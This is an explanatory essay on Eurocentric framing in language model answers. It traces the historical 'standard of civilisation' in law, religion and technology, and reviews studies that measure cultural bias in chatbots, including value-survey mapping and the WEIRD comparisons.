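# Eurocentrism in language model outputs: European law, religion and technology as default markers of civilisation

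## Where the three markers of civilisation come from

Eurocentrism is the habit of treating European experience and institutions as the centre of history, or as the standard for judging other societies. Scholars first used the word to criticise histories and economic theories, but it also describes some of what language models produce. When someone asks a model which societies were advanced in a given century, or what progress consists of, the answer can treat written law codes, Christianity or machinery as the things to look for. Each of these is a marker of civilisation, a feature whose presence supposedly shows that a society is civilised.

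The related term Western-centric is broader, covering Europe and the countries that Europeans settled, above all the United States. The difference matters because a model's answer can rest on American assumptions that have little to do with Europe. Few researchers have tested models on the idea of civilisation itself. Most have measured something close to it, such as how a model ranks countries or whose law it assumes applies. The history of the idea is well documented, and it explains why law, religion and machines became markers of civilisation but irrigation and care of the old, for example, did not.

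### The word and its critics

Writers were using the adjective "Eurocentric" by the 1920s. The noun is usually credited to Samir Amin, an Egyptian Marxist economist who used it in the 1970s while directing a United Nations planning institute in Dakar, and later made it the title of a book. Amin called Eurocentrism a "culturalist" distortion, and INFLIBNET's *Eurocentrism*, an Indian university teaching text, quotes his two-part definition. The first part holds that each people has a fixed cultural core that sets the course of its history, so Europe's rise came from something peculiarly European. The second holds that every other people should end up imitating Europe. The two parts conflict, since a people with a fixed core of its own could hardly become European by imitation. Amin thought the combination served to hide the contradictions of capitalism.

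Amin's main target was the familiar account of history that runs from Greece and Rome through Christian feudalism to European capitalism. Monoskop's catalogue entry for his book *Eurocentrism* describes that account as narrow and incorrect. Amin proposed a different sequence, which, as the political economist Morten Ougaard explains, begins with "communitarian" societies and moves on to "tributary" ones, with long-distance trade as an integral part. Amin Considered European feudalism a peripheral form of tributary society, whereas the older account treated medieval Europe as central to historical development.

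Amin also argued that Eurocentrism shapes cultures outside Europe from within, a point MERIP (1992) highlighted in its review of the book. In *Provincializing Europe* (2000), Dipesh Chakrabarty, a historian of South Asia, similarly observed that historians of India feel bound to refer to European history, while historians of Europe feel no such obligation in return. This asymmetry can exist without anyone openly claiming that Europe is superior. It is probably the closest parallel in the older literature to a language model's default, meaning the country or tradition the model supplies when a question names none.

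Scholars disagree about whether Eurocentrism is simply one ethnocentrism among many. Chinese officials placed China at the centre of the world for centuries, and imperial Japan had its own version. The geographer James Blaut argued that the European case is different because Europeans colonised on such a scale that they spread their model of the world to nearly everyone else. The nineteenth-century law of nations is good evidence for his view.

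### The standard of civilisation

European jurists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries derived international law from natural law, which in principle bound all human societies. By the end of the nineteenth century, their successors had dropped that view. In an essay for the Berlin arts centre HKW, the legal historian Antony Anghie writes that these later lawyers presented international law as a product of European history, valid only between "civilised" states, while also treating European practice as the measure for everybody. They used the "standard of civilisation" to decide which states counted as full members of international society.

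Linklater (2016), in *The 'Standard of Civilisation' in World Politics*, finds the classic ranking of peoples by civilisation in an 1883 treatise by the Scottish jurist James Lorimer, who divided humanity into three concentric zones: civilised, barbarous and savage. The inner zone contained Western states governed by law. The second contained China and Japan, which plainly had complex states but did not govern in the Western way. The third contained peoples without what Lorimer recognised as organised rule. The middle category, which other lawyers called "semi-civilised", let them rank China below Western states. Anghie points out that no European government could deny that China was highly civilised, so lawyers said that its civilisation was of a different sort.

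What did a state have to show in order to move inward? Gerrit Gong reconstructed the requirements in *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984), and Prott (1987), in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, a review of that book, lists five of them. A civilised state

1. guarantees life, dignity and property, and freedom of travel, commerce and religion, especially for foreigners;
2. has an organised bureaucracy that works with some efficiency, and can organise its own defence;
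3. follows international law, including the laws of war, and keeps a domestic system of courts, codes and published laws;
4. maintains permanent diplomatic channels;
5. conforms by and large to the accepted practices of "civilised" society, which ruled out slavery, polygamy and suttee (the burning of widows).

This is a historian's summary of practice. *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, a paper on the scholars who study states as members of a society, reports that nobody ever codified a set of criteria and that lawyers generally used the forms of government then current in Europe as the standard. Gong recognised that this was circular, because the norms were those of liberal Europe and a country that did not follow them was uncivilised by definition.

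The first requirement reflects pressure from European merchants, who wanted safety for themselves and their goods. In Linklater's account, the working test of a civilised state was whether it could and would protect the life, liberty and property of European travellers and traders. China failed this test because European observers objected to strangling as a punishment and to holding a whole group responsible for one member's crime.

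European powers made "capitulations" with states that did not meet the standard of civilisation. These treaties exempted European nationals from local courts and put them under their own consuls. Fidler (2001), in *The Return of the Standard of Civilization*, calls them the primary tool for applying the standard. He argues that, besides protecting foreigners, they opened domestic markets and pushed governments to rewrite commercial law so that local traders could compete. Britain obtained the Treaty of Nanking in 1842 by threatening to bombard the city. That treaty and a supplementary one in 1843 kept Chinese tariffs low and exempted British subjects from Chinese jurisdiction.

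Lawyers held that peoples in the outermost zone lacked sovereignty, so these peoples had no part in making the rules and no standing to object when a European state took their land. No African attended the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, which opened the continent to commercial exploitation and led to Leopold II of Belgium's control of the Congo Basin. According to Anghie (2012), in *Finding the peripheries*, the major European states controlled virtually all of Asia, Africa and the Pacific by 1914.

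Gong and Anghie interpret this record differently. Gong compared international society to a club with entry standards, in a passage quoted in E-IR's *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies*, and traced how China, Japan and Siam gave up their own standards to get in. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a club does not usually force outsiders to deal with it, whereas the English jurist John Westlake wrote that European states had needed to impose permanent diplomatic relations on the "Eastern empires". Anghie argues in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* that lawyers worked out the doctrine of sovereignty in the colonial encounter itself. He rejects the view that a finished European system later admitted new members. In what he calls the "dynamic of difference", lawyers posit a gap between a universal, civilised culture and a particular, uncivilised one,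 then devise techniques to close it. Closing one gap exposes another, so the process never ends. Gong and Anghie disagree about how deep the standard goes in modern law, but they agree on what it required and whom it shut out.

Non-European governments also adopted the standard. Thai, Chinese and Japanese acquired words for civilisation in the later nineteenth century (*siwilai*, *wenming*, *bunmei*), and Fukuzawa Yukichi's *Outline of a Theory of Civilization* (1875) presented Western development to Japanese readers as the measure of progress. Linklater adds that Japan's government colonised Taiwan partly to show that it, too, could civilise others. Text that measures societies against Europe therefore exists in many languages, and non-European authors wrote much of it.

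After 1945 the right of self-determination opened membership of international society to nearly all peoples, and the vocabulary changed. Anghie sees the old division between civilised and uncivilised in newer terms such as "developed" and "developing", "failed states" and "good governance". Gong suggested that the standard of civilisation might be replaced by human rights, or by a "standard of modernity" tied to living standards and technology. Neither writer treats every such judgement as disguised imperialism. Anghie accepts that it is vital to condemn states that grossly violate human rights, and that all states, including African and Asian ones, have now consented to the fundamental rules. He objects that a single scale from uncivilised to civilised is too crude.

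### Law

Gong's third requirement was a legal system with courts, codes and published laws. This tested the form of the law as much as its justice, so a community that settled disputes by unwritten custom could not meet it, however fair its decisions were. In Tokugawa Japan, the law that applied to a person depended on their status. Japan met the requirement by replacing this system with Meiji codes modelled on Western law.

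A remnant of the test is still in force in Article 38(1)(c) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations. The article includes "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations" among the sources of international law. The drafters of the statute for the Court's predecessor wrote the phrase in 1920, and the founders of the present Court kept it in 1945. Judge Fouad Ammoun of Lebanon attacked it in 1969 in a separate opinion in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases.

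The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies international law, has replaced the phrase "civilized nations" in its account of general principles of law. Its members had agreed early in the project that the phrase was anachronistic and that lawyers should stop using it. Under the Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), which its drafting committee settled in May 2025, a general principle exists only if "the community of nations" recognises it. The committee took those words from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as its chair explained in a statement to the Commission (2025). The full Commission adopted the text on second reading on 27 April 2026 and the commentaries that July, according to the bulletin of its *Seventy-seventh Session* (2026).

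In comments published by the United Nations, Brazil agreed that "civilized nations" was outdated but objected that its replacement, "community of nations", might let international organisations help to form the principles. The Commission's conclusions leave Article 38 unchanged, since only the states party to the Statute can amend it. Accurate quotations of the article, including those by language models, will therefore still contain "civilized nations".

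### Religion

Christianity was the older criterion. In 1520 the German author Johann Boemus published a compendium of the world's customs in which he attributed the beliefs of "Saracens and Turks" to a false prophet. The book went through some twenty editions in the following decades. International lawyers inherited the assumption. Henry Wheaton, whose *Elements of International Law* (1836) became a standard textbook, wrote that public law was limited, with slight exceptions, to the civilised and Christian people of Europe and those of European origin. Lorimer thought it was nonsense to talk of recognising Muslim states because he believed they could not return the recognition they asked for.

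The religious criterion loosened as diplomacy required. The Treaty of Paris admitted the Ottoman Empire to the public law of Europe in 1856, although the capitulations stayed in place. Religion still mattered after that, but less directly. Polygamy remained on the list of uncivilised practices, and the General Act of the Berlin Conference gave Christian missionaries special protection while promising freedom of worship to all.

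France's *mission civilisatrice*, or civilising mission, was the official justification for empire under the Third Republic, whose leaders were mostly anticlerical. Jules Ferry told the French parliament in July 1885 that superior races had a duty to civilise inferior ones. Georges Clemenceau replied that he had been more sceptical of such claims since hearing German scholars argue that France was bound to lose the war of 1870 because the French were an inferior race. *A Mission to Civilize* (1997), Alice Conklin's study of French West Africa, describes officials who understood the mission in republican terms and pursued it through railways, sanitation, schooling and the end of slavery. Yet Catholic missions ran many of the empire's schools. In Algeria, a decree of 1865 let Muslims apply for French citizenship only if they gave up Islamic law in family matters.

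The religious marker has two versions. In the first, Christianity is the sign of a civilised people. In the second, the sign is a secular order that keeps religion private, and Islam or an African religion falls short because it governs too much of life. Both versions take a European arrangement as the norm, but a search only for praise of Christianity would miss the second.

### Technology and the stages of progress

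Michael Adas, an American historian, traced the third marker, technology, in *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989). Early European travellers judged the peoples they met chiefly by religion, though many admired Chinese and Indian workmanship. Scientific knowledge began to count for more during the eighteenth century, and with industrialisation Europeans most readily cited the steam engine and the railway as proof of civilisation. Adas argued that this measure often mattered more than theories of race. It also looked objective, because machines could be counted. The slaughter of the First World War then shook European confidence that better machines meant a better civilisation. According to the essay for HKW, a Japanese diplomat had already expressed the same doubt. After Japan's fleet destroyed Russia's at Tsushima in 1905, he reportedly remarked, "We show ourselves at least your equal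 in scientific butchery", and said that Japan was at once admitted to the council tables.

Stage theories turned such comparisons into a historical sequence. Adam Smith taught that societies pass from hunting to herding, then to farming, and then to commerce. The French economist Turgot said of historical maps that moving across space meant moving back in time, so a living people in America could represent Europe's distant past. In his lectures on history, published in 1837, Hegel described world history as beginning in Asia and reaching completion in Europe, and he excluded most of Africa from it.

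The most explicit scheme came from the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan. His *Ancient Society* (1877) ranked societies from savagery through barbarism to civilisation and defined nearly every stage by an invention or a means of subsistence. The bow and arrow marked the start of upper savagery, pottery the start of barbarism, iron smelting the start of upper barbarism, and a phonetic alphabet the start of civilisation. Morgan's choice of inventions determined where each society ranked. He placed most Polynesians, who had settled islands across the Pacific by open-ocean navigation, in middle savagery because they did not use the bow. He placed Inca Peru, which had roads and administered millions of people, in middle barbarism because it lacked iron.

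### The dispute over Europe's lead

Historians still disagree about why north-western Europe grew rich first. One group credits European institutions. Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas, in *The Rise of the Western World* (1973), argued that secure property rights made it worthwhile to invest and invent. Eric Jones's *The European Miracle* (1981) added competition among many states, which limited what any one ruler could seize, and David Landes gave more weight to culture. These accounts trace Europe's lead to causes several centuries older than the factories.

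Earlier writers had often compared England with China as a whole. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz challenged them by comparing England with the Yangzi delta, China's richest region. He found similar living standards and comparably free markets until about 1750. Both regions were also running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England escaped this shortage because it had colonies across the Atlantic and coal close to its industries. Pomeranz calculated that replacing the New World cotton Britain used in 1830 with home-grown wool would have taken some 23 million acres of pasture, more than all the country's crop and grazing land. He also cited an estimate that matching British coal output in about 1815 would have taken 15 million acres of extra forest. The Yangzi delta had no such relief, since China's large coalfields lay far to the north-west.

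Later estimates have revised the date of the divergence without settling the debate. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li (2018) estimated Chinese income per head back to the year 980, and concluded that the divergence began earlier than Pomeranz had said but later than older Eurocentric accounts implied. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson (2005) combined the two explanations, arguing that Atlantic trade enriched merchants and that, where monarchs were already weak enough, these merchants then won institutions that protected property. Critics of the colonial explanation also point to Spain, which had a vast empire but industrialised late.

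An answer is therefore not Eurocentric merely because it credits European institutions, which is a respectable position in an open dispute. Scholars on all sides agree that Britain industrialised first, but income data cannot be used to determine whether industry is a measure of a society's worth.

### From old books to new answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. They then fine-tune it by training it further on example answers and on ratings of its own attempts, so that it answers questions usefully. The works of Lorimer and Morgan are long out of copyright and free to copy online, as are the encyclopaedias and schoolbooks that shared their assumptions. The collection also includes critics who quote them in order to disagree. In learning to predict such text, a model learns what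 usually follows the word "civilised", whether or not anyone still defends the judgement behind it. Fine-tuning can weaken or strengthen those associations, and only experiments can show how much each stage of training contributes.

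## Deciding what counts as Eurocentric framing

Testing a model for Eurocentric framing requires a rule for recognising it, and research on cultural bias often lacks one. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) surveyed 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias in language technology. A quarter of them gave no concrete definition of bias, and only 45% explained clearly why the behaviour they measured was a problem. These figures are rough because one person chose and coded the papers, and each paper counts for five percentage points. The summaries of individual papers are more informative because they show how the meaning of bias varied. One team treated bias as worse performance on non-Western material, another as favouring Western people and things, and a third as recommending Western medicine and omitting African traditional remedies. A model could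 easily have one of these faults without the others.

Some researchers instead claim too much. *Beyond Good Intentions* (2026), a survey of research on multilingual and low-resource language technology, found unsupported claims about decolonisation or saving communities in 11% of the articles it covered.

Framing is the choice of words, criteria and examples that makes an answer favour one view without stating anything false. It is harder to identify than error because checking the facts will not reveal it. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of the encyclopaedic knowledge that models can write out, gave a model different personas, or points of view, to write from. The persona changed what the text put first and how it was phrased, but had no consistent effect on how often the claims were correct.

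### Five features to check

The history of the standard of civilisation suggests five things to look for in an answer. The examples are invented to keep each pattern clear.

1. The model supplies a European case although the question names no place. Asked how people lived in the Middle Ages, it describes manors, knights and parish churches.
2. The model uses a European institution as the test. Asked whether a society had law, it answers no, because the society had no written code or professional judges.
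3. The model ranks societies by how close they come to Europe. It calls one African kingdom more advanced than its neighbours because its bureaucracy resembled a European one.
4. The model gives a colonial judgement in the narrator's own voice. It writes that an expedition "pacified" a district, without saying whose word that was.
5. The model leaves out non-European thinkers or precedents that bear on the question. Its account of the origins of social science starts with Montesquieu and omits Ibn Khaldun, the fourteenth-century North African historian.

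Real answers can be harder to classify, because the question may already contain a ranking. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) put four questions about development to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, and got 16 answers. One question asked for the difference between the "developed world" and the "underdeveloped world". Copilot first warned that the terms were too simple, then produced a table in which the developed world had "strong, diversified, industrialized economies" and the underdeveloped world had weak ones, often based on agriculture. The question had already divided the world in two, so only part of this apparent ranking by closeness to Europe came from Copilot, which treated industry as a sign of strength and farming as a sign of weakness. A question without the ranking would be a fairer test.

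Omissions in the same 16 answers are hard to judge. None of the four chatbots mentioned Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon or the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment. Dambisa Moyo, a Zambian economist who wrote a well-known book against aid, appeared once. Any short answer leaves out nearly everybody, so absence alone is weak evidence of Eurocentrism. Rodney's absence is the most serious, because his thesis answers the question about the "underdeveloped world". McKenna and Tshuma trace the chatbots' answers to the World Bank and mainstream development economics, but they do not count how many Western theorists the chatbots named. If the chatbots named none, they were leaving out theorists in general.

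Omissions are easier to see across many answers. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the themes in a model's descriptions of different continents and found them skewed. It called the result a "single story", the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's phrase for a one-sided account that is taken to represent a whole people.

A hiring study by Rao and colleagues, which Bhandari summarises, is a good example of one society's habits being used as the standard. The researchers had models score interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers, and the Indian candidates scored lower. Linguistic style, including vocabulary variety and sentence complexity, explained the gap, while changing the names to suggest another caste or religion did not.

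*An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (2025) gives an example of a colonial view in the narrator's voice. A model was asked why the Benin Bronzes were in an American museum. Its answer emphasised that the museum had "purchased" them and played down the fact that British forces had looted them in a colonial war. Both statements may be true, since a museum can honestly buy objects that were looted earlier, but the answer is Eurocentric in framing because it uses the purchase as the explanation.

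### Gemini on French West Africa

The January 2026 Brown Pundits blog post "F*ck Your Algorithm, My People Are Still Colonised" quotes a two-sentence summary of French colonial rule in West Africa by Google's Gemini. According to the summary, the French at first viewed Islam with suspicion "as an obstacle to civilization", then adapted their policies as Muslim subjects proved loyal. It adds that France struggled to balance "its civilizing mission against Islam's pervasive influence". The blogger calls this the vocabulary of empire and "Islamophobia by default".

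The blogger is wrong that the summary described Islam as an obstacle to civilisation. Gemini attributed that view to the French, as a historian might. The blogger's other objection, that the summary presents domination as administration, has some merit, since "managed large Muslim populations" is how an administrator would put it. But the summary also mentions discrimination, denial of citizenship, repression and resistance.

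Gemini's storyline is much the same as the one in Harrison's doctoral thesis, *French Attitudes and Policies Towards Islam in West Africa, c. 1900-1940* (1985), and did not come from colonial propaganda either. Officials feared Islam before the First World War, and the loyalty of African Muslims when war broke out helped to change their minds.

The blogger is right about "civilizing mission". Gemini used the empire's official justification, without quotation marks, as a plain name for what France was doing. In the same sentence, it put quotation marks around "Muslim power", another French self-description. Harrison puts "civilising mission" in quotation marks and treats it as rhetoric, adding that most Frenchmen went to the colonies to make a career.

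"Pervasive influence" is a weaker case, because Islam was widespread in much of the region. The problem is that the sentence contrasts Islam with a civilising mission, which presents Islam as an obstacle to civilisation. Gemini's second sentence thus repeats in the narrator's own voice an opinion that the first had attributed to the French.

The blogger's alternative history needs correcting too. The post calls Islam a "foundational civilisational order" in West Africa that shaped law, education and trade. That description fits the towns and courts of the savanna. According to Macmillan's *Islamic Revival and Expansion in Africa*, people there had practised Islam for five hundred to a thousand years by the early eighteenth century, but most farmers and herders still followed older religions. The French federation stretched from Mauritania, which was entirely Muslim, to Dahomey and the Ivory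 Coast, where most people were animist or Christian. Triaud (2000), in *Islam in Africa under French colonial rule*, adds that Islam in French-speaking Africa expanded most during the colonial period itself. An answer that made Islam the foundation of all West Africa would leave out the region's other religions.

The blogger did not question the word "initially", which is wrong if the summary is meant to cover the nineteenth century. Louis Faidherbe, who governed Senegal from 1854 to 1865, set up a Muslim court and Franco-Arab schools. Triaud quotes an official view that the spread of Islam was "a step toward civilization in West Africa". Officials who thought this way placed Muslims above their "fetishistic" neighbours and below Europeans. Their successors came to see Islam as a dead end, but still ranked peoples on the same scale. A reader who searched only for hostile remarks about Islam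 would miss the earlier praise, which ranks peoples just as plainly.

Counting words would not settle whether the framing is Eurocentric either. *LLMpedia* uses word lists to measure how favourably a text treats Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. "Civilizing", "trade" and "governance" count as positive, and "exploitation" and "resistance" as critical. Gemini's summary would score two positive words and one critical word. One of the positive words is "governance", which Gemini used only to say that debates about it continue. "Civilizing" would count as positive whether Gemini had adopted the phrase or quoted it to reject it.

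The summary contains one clear case of a colonial judgement in the narrator's voice and one doubtful case. Writing "what France called its civilising mission" would fix the first without removing any information. The post does not include the query that produced the summary, and if the query was about French policy, France would naturally be the subject of both sentences. Two sentences cannot show how often Gemini writes this way, or that Google is, as the blogger puts it, "endorsing a lens".

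### Measured outcomes and European forms

McKenna and Tshuma criticise all four chatbots in their study for uncritically explaining development through income, infrastructure, life expectancy and literacy. This objection conflates reporting differences between countries with Eurocentric framing. People in some countries measurably live longer or earn more than people in others, and an answer that hid this would mislead a student. An answer becomes Eurocentric when it uses a form that Europe happened to develop as the standard, for example by treating an economy as backward because it is agricultural, or a government as backward because it has no parliament, regardless of what life is like for the people who live under it.

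A useful check on a measure is whether a society could score well on it without becoming more like Europe. Life expectancy passes, since people can live long lives under many kinds of law, religion and family. A society can only score well on having a written legal code on the Western model by imitating the West. Industrial output is an intermediate case. Japan and Taiwan do well on it without being Western, but Japan industrialised while it was remaking its institutions on European lines.

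Whether literacy is a Eurocentric measure depends on the question. A literacy rate for 2026 is useful because people need to read contracts and medicine labels. But using literacy to judge whether the Inca were civilised is Eurocentric, because it repeats Lewis Henry Morgan's choice of the alphabet as the threshold of civilisation and ignores the knotted cords on which Inca officials kept their accounts.

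True figures can still make an answer slanted if the model selects only those on which Europe leads. It helps if the answer says what each figure measures and for which year, and does not use the figures to judge a whole society.

### European, American or Western

When McKenna and Tshuma asked ChatGPT to continue a story beginning "Sioux McKenna got out of bed and", it put the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, although McKenna is a South African academic. The setting would be as foreign to a reader in Lisbon as to one in Johannesburg, so this default is American rather than Eurocentric. It was also easy to change. When McKenna repeated the prompt while logged in to her own account, the character became a researcher in Makhanda who drank rooibos tea.

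Larger studies often cannot separate these defaults. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) had five models write interview scripts for a reporter talking to local people in ten countries, and another model judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. The reporter sounded like an outsider in 5% to 21% of scripts for the United States, depending on the model, and in 73% to 94% of those for Papua New Guinea. The scripts for China and Pakistan focused on tradition and how people traded it off against modernity, a small-scale version of the theory that societies advance through stages.

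The researchers call the pattern "Ameri-centric", but none of their ten countries was in Western Europe. If the models had treated France more like the United States than like Mexico, the default would be Western rather than American. The models treated Russia, the only country on the list with territory in Europe, as foreign in 42% to 62% of scripts, so being partly in Europe was not enough to prevent this.

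Survey-based studies also disagree about whose values chatbots reflect. *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues, 2024) cites one group of researchers who found mostly American values and another who found the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Neither description covers Europe as a whole, which also includes Catholic and Orthodox countries.

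Even the meaning of "Western" depends on who defines it. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) followed the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who defined the West by its roots in Greece and Rome, Christian traditions, the Latin alphabet and democratic government. They counted every European Union member as Western and excluded Turkey because of its Islamic heritage. They also excluded Chile and Argentina, although both are mainly Christian and use the Latin alphabet. Under this definition, a test for Western bias uses Christianity, one of the old markers of civilisation, to decide which countries are Western.

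The safest practice is to name the narrowest region that the comparison supports. A study can show a European default only if its models could also have produced an American one. If the study groups Europe and America together, "Western" is the better word.

### When a Western-leaning answer matches human rights

A model can lean towards Western opinion for reasons that many people would defend. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou and colleagues gave five models questions from the World Values Survey, a survey of people's beliefs in dozens of countries. WEIRD is a psychology label for populations that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. When asked whether it is justified for a man to beat his wife, GPT-3.5 answered "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of respondents in Tajikistan. The answer leans Western by the survey's measure, but moving it towards the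 world average would be hard to defend.

The study then tested whether less WEIRD models gave more answers that conflicted with human rights. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of three judge models found that it broke an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate, at 11.9%, and BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model and the least WEIRD of the five, had the highest, at 15.6%. The researchers concluded that the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs rises as models represent more cultures.

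The numbers only weakly support that conclusion. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, had a rate of 13.9%, almost the same as the 14.0% of Qwen, a Chinese model among the least WEIRD. Under the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, GPT-3.5 did worst, at 16.7%, while Qwen's rate was 13.7%. GPT-3.5 also agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

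The scoring also has problems. GPT-4, BLOOM and Qwen were both the judges and three of the five models tested, and some of the "violations" they counted were factual claims rather than opinions. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM said that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often". This is a claim about how elections work, but the judges counted it as a breach of the right to take part in free elections. The study shows that the two goals can conflict on particular questions, but with only five models, all now old, it does not establish a general trade-off.

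A normative cultural relativist would object to this exercise, believing that a person's own culture is the only source of standards for judging what that person does. On this view, scoring answers from Tajikistan against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights repeats what European lawyers did in the nineteenth century, with human rights in place of the old requirements. Vicsek and colleagues defend universal rights but accept that the United States has at times used them as a political tool.

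The usual reply comes from the political scientist Jack Donnelly, whom Vicsek and colleagues cite. Donnelly argues that human rights arose in response to modern markets and bureaucratic states, which threaten people wherever they appear, rather than from deep roots in Western culture. Western governments gave rights little priority before their own societies modernised. Western states also violate them, as the United States did at Guantánamo. A second reply is that relativism treats a culture as if all its members agreed. Coercion and propaganda may heavily influence what passes for a country's values, and the people a custom harms belong to the culture too.

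A model can hold a government to a human rights charter that it signed without using Europe as the standard, provided that the model holds European governments to their commitments in the same way. African, Arab and Southeast Asian governments have adopted their own charters, whose core principles overlap heavily with those of the Universal Declaration. A relativist can object that "modernity" is only another name for the top of the old hierarchy of civilisations. That would be a serious problem if the case for rights rested on their history alone, but these charters give it another basis.

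One drawback of adapting answers to a user's presumed culture is that chatbots may express less support for LGBTQ+ people. In February 2024 Vicsek and colleagues collected 800 replies from two chatbots to statements such as "being gay is wrong", sometimes adding that the user was a conservative Muslim, an Orthodox Christian, or a resident of Russia or Saudi Arabia. When told nothing about the user, Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, devoted 54% of its words to open support for gay people or LGBTQ+ people in general. The share fell to 28% for both religious groups but stayed at about 53% for the two countries. ChatGPT 3.5 started at 14% and fell to 8% for both religious groups. Neither chatbot became openly hostile. They devoted more words to background and the range of opinions, and Bard devoted far fewer to rights when the user was religious.

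The five features therefore do not include agreement with Western opinion. "Beating a wife is never justified" uses no European case or institution as its standard and ranks no society. "No civilised country still tolerates it" adds a ranking of countries to the same moral judgement, and only the ranking should be removed.

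## Choosing a way to measure it

An auditor has to choose between three ways of measuring how often a model frames its answers in a Eurocentric way. In a value survey, the model answers questions written for people, and the auditor compares its answers with national averages. In a forced-choice test, the model must pick one option without explaining why. In an open-answer test, the model replies as it would to any user, and readers score the replies by a stated rule.

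| Instrument | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Value survey | Which countries' average opinions the model's answers resemble | How the model describes other societies, or what it treats as civilised |
| Forced choice | Which way the model leans when it has to choose, over very many comparisons | Whether the model would make the comparison, or lean at all, if left free |
| Open answers scored by readers | The criteria, examples and wording that a user would see | A result that does not depend on the readers and their rule |

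The common claim that language models have Western values rests largely on value surveys, which researchers have used heavily. That claim is fairly well supported, but it concerns people's values today, which are quite different from how models frame history and progress.

### From ten answers to a point on a map

The World Values Survey has recorded beliefs about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981, mostly through interviews in people's homes. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to draw a map that places countries close together if their people give similar answers. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed models on the same map in four steps.

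1. They took the answers of 393,536 people to the ten questions, which cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and personal autonomy.
2. They reduced the ten answers to two scores by principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of answers on which people differ most. One score runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and care for the environment. The other runs from traditional to secular values. To match the published map, they rescaled the scores as x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.
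3. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and put the ten questions to it. They converted its answers to scores with the weights from the human data, then averaged the results over ten wordings of the instruction.
4. They measured the straight-line distance between the model and each country: d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

The two axes account for 39% of the variation in people's answers, so the map leaves out most of the differences between respondents. Two models at the same point on it can still give different answers about abortion or national pride.

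### Where the models landed

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) treated OpenAI's GPT as one more country in a survey of 94,278 people in 65 nations, drawing 1,000 answers per question from the model. It compared GPT with each nation on all 262 variables that remained after cleaning the data, rather than on the two-axis map. GPT grouped first with the United States and Uruguay, then with a cluster that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. It was farthest from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

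They also measured how closely GPT's answers tracked the average answers in each nation. The match weakened with a nation's cultural distance from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations. It strengthened with national income and with the United Nations' Human Development Index, with a correlation of 0.85 for each. GPT therefore resembled rich, highly developed countries at least as clearly as it resembled culturally American ones, and the data cannot separate the two. On two of the main dimensions of difference, GPT was an outlier from every nation, so even the nearest country may be a poor match.

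Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with 107 countries and territories and found that all were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. The "Protestant European" label is approximate, since Andorra is Catholic. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but their positions on the secular axis varied. Atari and colleagues found the United States nearest, while Tao and colleagues found Finland, so the results support "Western" better than "American" or "European". Tao and colleagues also tested a remedy called cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country would.

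The models in both studies are now old. In an interview for *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), Atari said that the results stayed largely the same with newer models and with a Spanish translation of the questions. Spanish is a weak test of whether language matters, because it is a European language with a lot of text online.

### Replication and noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping with twelve models from American, French, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in its self-expression half. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), about 0.45 from the reference position of (3.35, 0.50) in the earlier work. That distance is small compared with the 4.10 previously found between GPT-4o and Jordan.

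The models fall on the same half of the map, but they are too far apart to say that they share a culture. GPT-4o-mini was at (6.05, −1.72) and Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, was at (1.81, 3.96). They are about 7 units apart, farther than GPT-4o was from Jordan.

Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes of the Western position: the English prompts, the training text and the values of the American developers. Nguyen and Ahmad focused on the training text. If training text determines a model's position, Chinese models should be nearer to China, and a model with extra training on Arabic should be nearer to Arab countries. The results did not follow this pattern. Three Qwen2.5 models, trained heavily on Chinese text, scored between 1.81 and 3.38 for self-expression. Yi-6B, also Chinese, was at (3.28, 0.53), very close to the GPT reference point.

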